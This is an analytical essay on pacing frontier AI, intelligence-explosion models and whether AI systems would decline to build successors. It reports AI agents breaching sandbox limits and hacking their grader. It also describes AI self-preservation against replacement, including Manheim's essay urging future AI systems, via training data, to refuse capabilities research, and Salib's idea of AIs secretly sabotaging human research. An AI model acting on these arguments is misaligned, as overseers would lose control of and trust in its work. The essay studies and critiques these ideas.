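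Two things changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI's help in building the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack their grader. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

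Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. The incident supports only part of this claim, since it is evidence that researchers now have real failures to study, but not of how long they will need to fix them.

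Amodei expects progress to keep feeling fast even with pacing. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its rivals do. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

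Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter on pacing, has listed work that a slower pace would allow time for, including better interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), practice for independent auditors, stronger controls on AI systems, thorough investigations of individual incidents and better defences against biological threats. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond says the gaps between models used to give people time to test each one and strengthen their defences. If AI shortens those gaps to days, people will have to lengthen them deliberately.

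*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially as Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This objection is strongest against voluntary promises. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal that governments require evaluators at every frontier company, because such a rule would not depend on his judgement.

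### The case for stopping first

In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes safe development is possible. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.)

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with help from AI systems. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

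Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which sets out the group's earlier proposals, also concentrates on minimising existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

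Lifland supports several of the laws Amodei proposes, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The two differ mainly over how hard alignment is. If it needs a decade of work, an extra year or two leaves most of the danger in place. A very long pause would have large downsides and little benefit if two years of work were enough. Nobody can settle this by measurement yet, because nobody has had a superintelligent system to align.

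Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After the November essay, in which Anthropic promised only a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, he changed the figure to 85. He thinks the driver needs to stop the car in either case.

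Slowing down does help a driver who can see a little way ahead. A car at 50 km/h brakes in about a third of the distance it needs at 90, so it could stop short of an edge that it would have gone over at the higher speed. How well the comparison fits AI depends on how much warning people get of danger. If they get some, as they arguably did with the Hugging Face incident, pacing gives them more time to react. But only stopping is safe if the first clear sign of danger could come too late to act on.

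Häggström thinks a developer should stop even if its rivals carry on, since anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, reaches the same conclusion from incentives. He denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation is very dangerous and one company's halt makes it easier for others to follow. He grants that this depends on how great the danger is. In the two-developer game, where a win was worth 100, going slow was the better reply to a fast rival only if a disaster was worth less than −420. Anyone who would stop alone has to believe that the danger is about that extreme, or that stopping would change what rivals do.

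Opinion on this was moving in the second half of 2026. In August, the US senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and quoted their companies' past promises to do so if safety measures fell behind. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving that month, but was a lot less confident than two weeks earlier. By December, Häggström was counting him among the critics of *Against SURA*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".)

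### The warning of September 2026

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is the most prominent warning so far. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

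Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, because a developer can run many copies of an AI system at once, and these copies would then help build better successors. According to Stan, the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Dong (2026), reporting on the paper for Wallstreetcn, gives the numbers behind the warning. Research on three areas of AI puts r, the return to research, at about 1.2 to 1.9. In the two-equation model, each doubling of capability would then take 89% to 72% as long as the one before. If AI did all the research and these returns held, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

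An explosion looks less likely on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1, and Chan and colleagues themselves consider an explosion far from certain. Olson reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) that they cite familiar technical limits, such as scarce computing power and slow training runs.

Even so, they think the possibility is dangerous enough to need urgent attention. New threats, such as AI-enabled pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, could arrive faster than society can adapt. People might have little oversight of research done by machines and could permanently lose control of the results. A modest lead could also become decisive, and the mere prospect of this might provoke an international conflict. Chan and colleagues ask governments to:

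- find out how far automation has gone, by placing auditors inside frontier companies and making the companies report how much research AI does, how fast it advances and whether it takes part in high-stakes decisions;
- develop ways to constrain an explosion, such as a speed limit on capabilities, safety requirements for further development, the power to shut down risky experiments, and international agreements with tools for checking compliance;
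- prepare society, with emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control, and with better means for citizens and public bodies to detect and contest harmful uses of AI.

Much of this would be worth doing even if an explosion were unlikely. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," the paper warns, "the window for action may close." If a year's progress took five weeks, about five years' worth would happen in the six months it took to pass a law. But the ability to slow down is useful only if governments know when to use it, and people who support the paper's requests can still disagree about when that is.

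### When extra time is worth most

A month of delay may improve safety more late in the explosion than early in it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) divides safety work into the periods before and after developers first have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he leaves loosely defined. Before that point, researchers can study only earlier systems. Afterwards, they can examine the AGI itself, run it under restrictions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects safety work after AGI to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, at roughly the pre-AGI rate for several years, and very slowly after that.

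His advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. In some versions of his model, hurrying the first stage is best because the productive stage then starts sooner. These rates of progress are assumptions, though Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a reason to take them seriously. Researchers may learn little about superintelligence from today's models if they could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023.

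AI could help a lot with safety research. In the two-equation model, once capability has doubled three times, a month of AI work on safety achieves as much as eight months did at the start. But people have to be able to trust that work. A misaligned system might do safety research badly on purpose, and even an aligned one might produce results that look sound but aren't. Lifland calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous".

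Other preparations gain less from cleverer AI, so time early on is more valuable for them. Auditors need practice, legislatures take months to pass laws, and governments have to negotiate with each other and test ways of checking compliance.

A late pause is also harder to time. If r is 2, the fourth doubling of capability takes about two months, so a developer that stops two months late ends up with a system twice as capable as it intended. A late pause may lose a developer more of its lead too, as it does in Gan's model.

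It therefore seems best to build the means of slowing down early and save much of the delay for when researchers have capable systems to study. Stopping now, as Lifland proposes, makes more sense if nobody can count on being able to stop later.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and thinks it is wrong to compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. It could also protect people from war, new bioweapons and other dangers, and a delay would leave them exposed to these dangers for longer.

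In his simplest model, people alive now can expect another 40 years without superintelligence. If they build it and it goes well, death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. Suppose that building it at once would kill everyone with probability x. Average life expectancy still rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The thresholds compare building at once with never building, and they ignore the fact that most people would refuse a gamble that is very likely to kill them, however long the life on offer.

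Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let p be the risk of disaster today, and let safety work reduce it at a continuous rate k. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

t = (1/k) × ln[p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or no wait at all if this is negative. With a risk of 20% that safety work halves every year, k is 0.69 and the best wait is 2.6 years. Bostrom's tables give these results for other cases:

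| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launch is short if safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, but also if it is very slow, because people die during the wait for little improvement in safety. A short wait can therefore be a good sign or a very bad one. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 3% if it halves every year, but while it is still about 19% if it falls by only 10% a year.

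The model allows a 19% chance of killing everyone partly because it counts only the lives of people who already exist, a restriction that Bostrom adopts deliberately. Anyone who also cares about future generations has reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a few years' delay would prevent very few. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made disaster less likely. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the wait, because it makes a 1,400-year life worth less. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years.

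In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent. That reading is fair for the top row of the table, where Bostrom's model recommends no delay even at a 50% starting risk. But elsewhere, at the same starting risk, the model recommends waiting between 1.7 and 9.4 years unless safety work is making almost no progress.

Societies have accepted losses of this kind before. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing half a million people a year. The ban shows that people can restrain a useful technology for decades, but also that excessive caution can be deadly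 and slow to end.

### How a pause can backfire

A pause can also make the later explosion faster. Chips, money and ideas may accumulate while developers wait, and AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models one version of this effect, measuring capability as the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency (computation per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per unit of computation). The explosion starts when the total reaches a fixed level. If a pause holds back software while spending and hardware efficiency keep growing, developers reach that level with more chips and more software improvements still to find. AI systems can then find those improvements quickly, without waiting for new factories.

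More chips also mean more AI researchers, because the computers that trained an AI system can then run many copies of it. In this model, a hundredfold rise in spending allows ten times as many copies, which use up the remaining software improvements about three times as fast. If developers use up their room to spend more three times as fast before the explosion, its top speed more than doubles. A pause that mainly slowed software research would have a similar effect.

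The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. The author chose several of the numbers arbitrarily and did the work in only 33 hours. Raising spending early doesn't change the top speed if developers would have reached their spending limit before the explosion anyway. A pause that held back chips and spending along with software would also avoid most of the problem.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security might push it into military projects. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because whoever was in charge could always find a reason to wait a little longer.

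Bostrom thinks a leading developer can use its lead to pause and take precautions with relatively little danger, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is also more likely to continue after it is no longer needed. A worldwide ban, if it worked, would prevent careless rivals from continuing elsewhere, but enforcing it might take an oppressive degree of control. The risk of backfire is therefore greatest for the long pauses that Lifland thinks are necessary.

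Grace replies that people tend to treat any pressure towards AI as irresistible. They dismiss a rule as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, though it might still delay some of them. Many objections to a pause depend on amounts, such as how much work would move abroad and how much more careless it would be there, so naming these problems does not show that they outweigh the benefits.

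### How long a delay is worth having

A simple formula brings the costs of haste and delay together. Let T be the length of the takeoff in years. Suppose that haste costs a/T, so that taking twice as long halves the expected harm, and that delay costs b for every year. The total loss is

L = a/T + b × T

Making the takeoff slightly longer saves a/T² for each extra year and costs b. The loss is smallest where the two are equal, which happens at

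T = √(a/b)

If everything at stake counts as 1, a is 0.2 and b is 0.01, then a one-year takeoff loses 20% through haste, and each year of delay loses 1%. (For comparison, 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.75% of the world's population a year.) The best takeoff length is then √20 years, or about 4.5 years.

A developer in a race has another cost to consider, because it loses ground to its rivals while it waits. If this costs it a further 0.34 a year, its b is 0.35 and its preferred takeoff lasts √(0.2/0.35) years, or about nine months. The world does not share this extra cost, since what one developer loses its rivals mostly gain. These are the world's losses at different speeds:

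| Length of takeoff | Loss from haste | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 26.7% | 0.8% | 27% |
| 1 year 9 months | 11.4% | 1.8% | 13% |
| 2 years 9 months | 7.3% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 4 years 6 months | 4.4% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 9 years | 2.2% | 9.0% | 11% |

The developer's choice triples the loss, even though the developer fears the harm from haste as much as everyone else does. Easing the rivalry a little would not help much. Halving the extra cost would lengthen the developer's preferred takeoff only to about 13 months, and the cost would have to fall by almost 90% for the developer to prefer two years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds a similar gap between private and public interests. In that model, taking a risk of a few percent can be rational for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so sharing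 safety techniques does not always make the world safer.

With these numbers, one extra year halves the loss and a second brings it close to the minimum, which is the pattern Amodei expects. Someone with Lifland's view of alignment might set *a* at 2. The loss from haste would then still be 73% in a takeoff of 2 years and 9 months, and the best length would be √200, or about 14 years. Nobody has measured *a*, so the formula cannot be used to tell which view is right.

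All of these numbers are illustrative. The formula treats every year as equally useful and assumes that people spend the time on safety. It leaves out overhangs, future generations and the chance that one developer's restraint will encourage others. It also stops working at extreme values. A developer that lost 0.34 a year would have nothing left to lose after three years, and when *a* is 2, the loss from a takeoff of less than two years would exceed everything at stake.

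People will also learn more as they go, so they need not fix T in advance. Bostrom's most elaborate model includes repeated safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. These tests can identify a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, people do better if they launch sooner when systems keep passing and wait longer when they keep failing, rather than setting a date beforehand, provided that whoever is in charge will act on a bad result.

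## The view that AI systems would hold back

AI systems, like companies and governments, may have a reason to slow an intelligence explosion. People fear superintelligence because they do not know how to make a more capable system share their goals. An AI system that builds its successor faces the same difficulty, called the successor alignment problem. A system that cannot solve it has a reason not to build the successor, and once AI systems do most of the research, their reluctance could slow the explosion. This argument requires only that AI systems act as if they want to achieve goals, whether or not they have feelings.

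### The successor alignment problem

Theorists have usually expected AI systems to pursue greater capability, because it helps with almost any goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives a classic list of subgoals that a rational system would adopt whatever its purpose: becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from change, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The first two can conflict, because training that makes a system more capable may also change its goal.

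*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a very short essay, argues that if alignment is hard, a misaligned AI will not build a more powerful version of itself, because it cannot guarantee that the new version would share its goals. By this argument, a misaligned AI could lead a fast takeoff only if it could solve alignment itself.

"Impossible" is too strong, since an agent can knowingly take a risk. Suppose that an AI system counts what it can achieve by itself as 1. A successor would achieve g times as much if it shared the system's goal, and nothing if it did not. If q is the probability that it would share the goal, building it is worth q × g, which beats staying put whenever

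q > 1/g

A 10% chance of success is enough to justify a successor ten times as effective. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore accept very poor odds. But if an AI's goal is to keep one factory running, and a successor would do that only 5% better, the AI needs to be more than 95% sure of success.

The system can also wait until it knows more about alignment. Suppose that g is 10, that waiting would raise q from 50% to 95%, and that the delay would forfeit a tenth of what the successor could achieve. Building at once is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.55, so the system should wait. The successor alignment problem is mainly a reason to delay, but a weak one for a system that expects its developer to replace it in six months, because that system may not be running when a solution arrives.

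People would face a version of the problem even if they wanted only one trait to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers guarantees by the United States that its AI systems will refuse certain kinds of help. Such a guarantee does little good if a system can help build a successor that does not refuse. Each generation of systems would therefore have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the trait on, the trait would have only about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. A reliable method of passing traits on would also be risky, because people could use it to lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

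### Gans's paperclip-making AI

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) turns the successor alignment problem into an economic model. It starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Gans examines whether such an AI would choose to gather the power it needs to do this.

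There are no property rights in the model. Each person has a strength, s, between 0 and 1, and can take everything from anyone weaker. A person of strength s holds resources f(s). The AI starts with a strength of 0 but can raise it to y at a cost of c(y). It then takes the resources of everyone weaker than y, which leaves it with

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

to turn into paperclips. It keeps gaining strength as long as the next person's resources, f(y), are worth more than the extra cost of overpowering them, c′(y).

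For example, suppose that people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and that an AI needs 40y² units to reach a strength of y. Additional strength gains the AI resources at a rate of 100 and uses them at a rate of 80y, which is at most 80. The AI therefore goes to a strength of 1, takes everything, and has 60 units left for paperclips. If strength required twice as many resources, the AI would stop at 0.625 and leave the strongest people alone.

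So far the AI has improved itself directly. Gans then adds two assumptions:

- an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that have targeted goals of their own;
- gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The power-seeking AI wants only power. Once switched on, it is stronger than the paperclip AI, and it uses everything it can seize, including the paperclip AI's resources, to become stronger still. Requiring it to hand over whatever it does not need would not help, because it always needs more. The paperclip AI expects to get no paperclips if it switches the power-seeking AI on and some if it does not, so it leaves it off. The paperclip AI then has to get its steel by trading with people, who are no worse off for having built the paperclip AI.

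The paperclip AI has no such reason to avoid AIs that specialise in research, such as finding ways to make paperclips out of wood. It can withhold resources from these AIs because they have no power, and they have the same reason it does to avoid switching on a power-seeking AI. Research in Gans's model therefore continues at whatever speed justifies the resources it uses, so the model gives more reason to expect a safer explosion than a slower one.

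That depends on separating the ability to do research from the ability to gain power, which is hard with general-purpose models. A system that can do AI research can usually also write software and look for security flaws, and it might find ways to take resources without a specialist's help. If so, the paperclip AI would have to be wary of research AIs too, and its caution would start to slow research.

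Gans raises two objections himself. One is that the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of collecting resources, handing them over and then stopping. He replies that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished. If there were any chance someone would need it again, it would stay on and keep gathering power, at the paperclip AI's expense.

The other, more serious objection is that an AI might be able to improve itself directly and still commit to its original goals. It would then need no specialist and would go back to taking everything. Gans writes that his paper cannot establish whether this is possible and that researchers should concentrate on finding out.

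An AI could follow part of Gans's logic, holding back from improvements that would threaten its goals, and still gain dangerous power. SuperSummary's guide to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. Sable tries to improve itself but discovers that further training would alter its goals, and it is not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. It stays as it is, but runs many instances of itself and steals or diverts computing power. In a passage that appears in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it builds narrow versions of itself that are smarter in one field, such as biomedicine, and damaged so that they follow orders. These are close to Gans's research AIs.

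### Why an AI system cannot simply copy its goals

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) makes the fullest case that AI systems would hold back, without relying on Gans's two assumptions. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, defends three claims. An AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including an improved version of itself. It would probably notice this danger before it knew how to remove it. And AI systems that wished to avoid improvement could resist it together. If all three claims are right, self-improvement is fairly unlikely even once it becomes possible.

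The fear comes from the standard case for AI risk, which holds that highly capable systems can have any goal, that almost any goal gives them reasons to gain resources and protect themselves, and that alignment is hard. None of these premises depends on who built the system, so an AI system has as much cause to worry about the systems it creates as people have to worry about the ones they create.

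An AI system appears to have one advantage over people, who cannot write down everything they care about. It has an objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, and could copy it into a successor. Suppose a paperclip-making AI does this, and the function rewards each system for the paperclips it makes itself. The two systems then compete for steel, and the successor is better at getting it.

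The AI could avoid this rivalry by connecting both systems to a single score, computed by the same code and stored in the same place. But a system may not care about its score, because during training it can come to pursue something else that merely accompanied high scores. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people came to care about food and sex instead, and learning about evolution did not change that. Salib doubts that many people would give up the goal of not starving to make their descendants 20% more fertile.

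Researchers have seen goal misgeneralisation in real systems. In one experiment, an AI scored points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib thinks this will usually happen to highly capable systems. Many goals earn nearly the same reward in training, so a system is more likely to learn one of these than the intended goal. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around, just as it is easier to plan a morning around food than around one's number of descendants. And developers discard systems that manipulate their own score, which removes some of those that cared about the score itself.

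Suppose the paperclip AI learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. It trains a successor on the same score, and the successor discovers that casting is cheaper than bending. The score goes up, but the result is a disaster for an AI that values bending. To prevent this, the AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters and transfer them, which requires interpretability that neither it nor people have.

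An AI system would not solve the problem by retraining itself instead of building a separate system, because its goals could change along the way. Frequent backups might not help either. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib responds to a reader who suggested backups by saying that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones.

Even exact copies, which look safer because they start with the same goals, could come into conflict. If the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", the copies would compete for metal. Salib expects goals to refer to the system that holds them, because training rewards a system for what it does. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little. Large groups can also behave in ways that no member intended, as companies and governments do.

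The worry that an AI system's copies would act as rivals looks weaker after the Hugging Face incident. Amodei says the agents in that incident sacrificed themselves for their group, which rivals would not do. One incident proves little about other systems, but it suggests that training need not produce selfish goals. If copies generally cooperate, an AI system can multiply its research effort by copying itself, without solving the successor alignment problem. Salib himself accepts that some upgrades, such as slightly faster processors, carry less risk.

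### Six orders of events

Salib's next claim is about timing. Whether an AI system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. These are the six possible orders:

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What happens to the speed | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself, seeing the risk, aligning a successor | The AI improves at once, stops when it sees the risk, and resumes when it can align a successor | Moderate |
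| Improving itself, aligning a successor, seeing the risk | It improves at once and never stops | High |
| Seeing the risk, improving itself, aligning a successor | It waits until it can align a successor, perhaps for a long time | Low |
| Seeing the risk, aligning a successor, improving itself | It waits until it has learned to do both | Low |
| Aligning a successor, seeing the risk, improving itself | It improves as soon as it can and never stops | High |
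| Aligning a successor, improving itself, seeing the risk | It improves as soon as it can and never stops | High |

In the two-equation model, an AI that waits takes its own share of research capacity out of use, so u falls. When the AI learns to align a successor, u jumps back up. If chips have piled up in the meantime, the explosion could then be faster than it would have been without the wait. The same could happen after a pause by people.

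Salib thinks AI systems will probably gain the abilities in order of difficulty: seeing the risk, then deliberately improving themselves, then aligning a successor. To see the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs the skill to advance the state of the art in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because few of the possible capable systems are aligned, and anyone searching for one is likely to find many ways of building misaligned systems first.

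The evidence from 2024 fitted this ranking. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, but it was not very good at machine learning research.

GPT-4's explanations are weak evidence, though, because a model can repeat an argument from its training text without having goals to protect. Salib's ranking covers only systems that improve AI in pursuit of their own goals. He excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, though he considers them a serious danger. Such tools could do the research without ever recognizing a risk. The more research AIs resemble them, the less useful his ranking is for predicting the speed of progress.

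Salib thinks that if his ranking is wrong, the reasons would mostly be good news. If aligning a successor is easier than improving AI, people should solve alignment soon, because they can already improve AI. If alignment is easier even than seeing the risk, it would have to happen by accident, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent system discovers the same moral principles. That would be safe only if the principles suited people. The remaining possibility is that AI systems can improve AI before they can see the risk. An AI would then improve for a while and stop at about human level, since nearly all people can see the risk. Salib rates a world where this is likely as moderately or highly dangerous.

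His second claim also assumes that a successor would be much more capable than its maker. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that an AI system could start by building a successor only slightly more capable than itself, which it could still trust.

### A plateau at human level

Salib predicted from this ranking that progress will stall for a time when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He defines human level as the ability to do every intellectual task about as well as an average person. Such an AI would understand the danger but could not yet remove it. People and AI systems would then be about equally able to solve alignment, so people would have a real chance to solve it first and align the existing systems to human interests.

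In *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), an interview about the paper, Salib concedes that an AI slightly smarter than people might solve alignment sooner than they do. He concludes only that immediate self-improvement should not be the default expectation.

No plateau had appeared by late 2026. At Anthropic, AI agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, and METR found that progress there had sped up. AI is far better at machine learning research than the GPT-4 that Salib had in mind, though its abilities are still uneven and it arguably has not yet matched the average person at everything.

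This does not refute Salib, because people choose the projects, assign the work and decide when to train the next model. He warned that people could waste the plateau by pushing capabilities past human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level AIs and letting them coordinate freely. The large teams of agents at AI companies in 2026 are a step in that direction. The speed-up does not show whether AI systems would hold back if the decision were theirs, but it does show that a forecast of the speed cannot rely on their reluctance while people direct the work.

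### Whether AI systems could hold back together

Even if every AI system wanted to wait, each might fear that another would go ahead. Salib's third claim is that AI systems could solve this problem more easily than people could. He cites work in algorithmic game theory on two means of cooperation that people lack: AI systems might show each other their code, and an AI might be able to predict what an exact copy of itself would do.

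The two-developer game shows how visible code could help. Suppose the players are AI systems that can read each other's programs before the game starts. The payoffs are the original ones: 57 each if both go slow, 42 each if both go fast, and 69 for a fast player against a slow one, which gets 21. If both run a program that goes slow when the other program is identical and fast when it is not, both go slow and get 57. A player that switches to a different program in the hope of getting 69 faces a fast rival and gets at most 42, so neither has a reason to switch and no court or treaty has to enforce the arrangement.

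Copies may not need to read anything. If two copies in the same position always decide alike, the only possible results are 57 each if they go slow and 42 each if they go fast, so both should go slow. Prediction alone is not enough, because a player that is certain its rival will go slow still gains by going fast, unless the rival's choice would change along with its own.

Whether AI systems would hold back depends partly on which game they are playing. Salib notes that AI development may be a stag hunt, in which restraint is best for each player as long as the others also show it. The two-developer game became a stag hunt when a disaster counted as −100, and each developer then needed only a reliable prediction that the other would go slow in order to go slow itself.

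Salib notes in a footnote that reading code is difficult because the relevant parts of a modern AI system are billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Two copies can check that their files are identical without understanding them, but models from different companies would have to read each other's goals. An AI system that could do that could probably also read its successor's goals, and would have much less to fear from building one. This way of coordinating therefore works worst between rival companies' models, and when they can't read their successors' goals, which is when they have most reason to hold back.

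Salib also argues that AIs would at first find it easier to coordinate than people do, because there would be fewer of them. Perhaps several dozen companies and government laboratories around the world can make breakthroughs in machine learning, and many of them cannot talk to each other freely. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with, and a few more might follow. But people would probably keep building new ones, and agreement would become harder as the number grew.

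So the AI systems might also try to stop people from building better models. They could corrupt a research team's data, plant bugs in its code, damage its hardware or produce false results that lead it into dead ends. They would have an extra motive, since people stop running old models when better ones arrive. Salib suggests that such sabotage might prevent people from destroying themselves. But AI systems that could sabotage research across the world without being caught would already be beyond human control, which is a serious drawback of slowing the explosion this way.

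Developers are trying to prevent such behaviour. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave. The model must not sabotage tasks, secretly hold back effort, try to influence its own training without permission, or collude with copies of itself in unsafe behaviour. It must report unsafe behaviour by other AIs if the appropriate people ask. A model that followed these rules could not take part in Salib's secret campaign, though the rules would still allow it to decline a task openly.

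### Refusing to build a replacement

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim (2025) argues that AI systems should openly refuse this work. Most of the essay addresses AI systems of the near future, which may do research more independently than today's. These systems could in principle read it, because developers train models on public text. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Salib, similarly remarked that Salib's paper would presumably enter the training data of a later GPT model, which would then learn the argument.

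Manheim objects to the word "self-improvement" because a model that helps with AI research is building its replacement, not improving itself. Its developer will discard it as soon as the replacement is ready, so the model gains nothing even if its company wins the race. This gives it a stronger reason to hold back than most human researchers have, since they expect to survive their project's success.

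A model might accept successors that shared its goals, but Manheim thinks they are unlikely to. Companies will try to align each generation with their own aims and will probably fail, and the result is unlikely to match the current model's goals either. The companies that move fastest will do the least to ensure alignment goes well. A model that trusts human oversight to prevent disaster should want evidence that the oversight works, and Manheim says there is none.

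Manheim argues that even AI systems that might welcome people losing control could be harmed by it, because no one else would necessarily gain that control. Unrestrained competition could leave every AI system struggling for resources with none to spare, which would be about as bad for them as for people. He concludes that AI systems with any freedom to choose their research should refuse any work that isn't purely for safety.

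Manheim admits that the argument is unlikely to influence current systems, which lack the independence to act on it. But he thinks AI systems will need that independence to direct research themselves. To make a successor behave as intended, a system has to understand the successor's incentives, and the same understanding would let it see that building the successor is against its own interests. He also admits that developers could punish refusals or keep trying until a model complies, and that AI systems may fail to coordinate just as people do.

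The prospect of being replaced gives an AI system that cares only about its own survival a good reason to want progress to stop, but a much weaker reason to refuse on its own to help. A developer could keep an old model's files and promise to run it again, in which case the model would lose much less by helping. Refusing may not save the model either, because the developer can finish building the replacement with another model or with human researchers.

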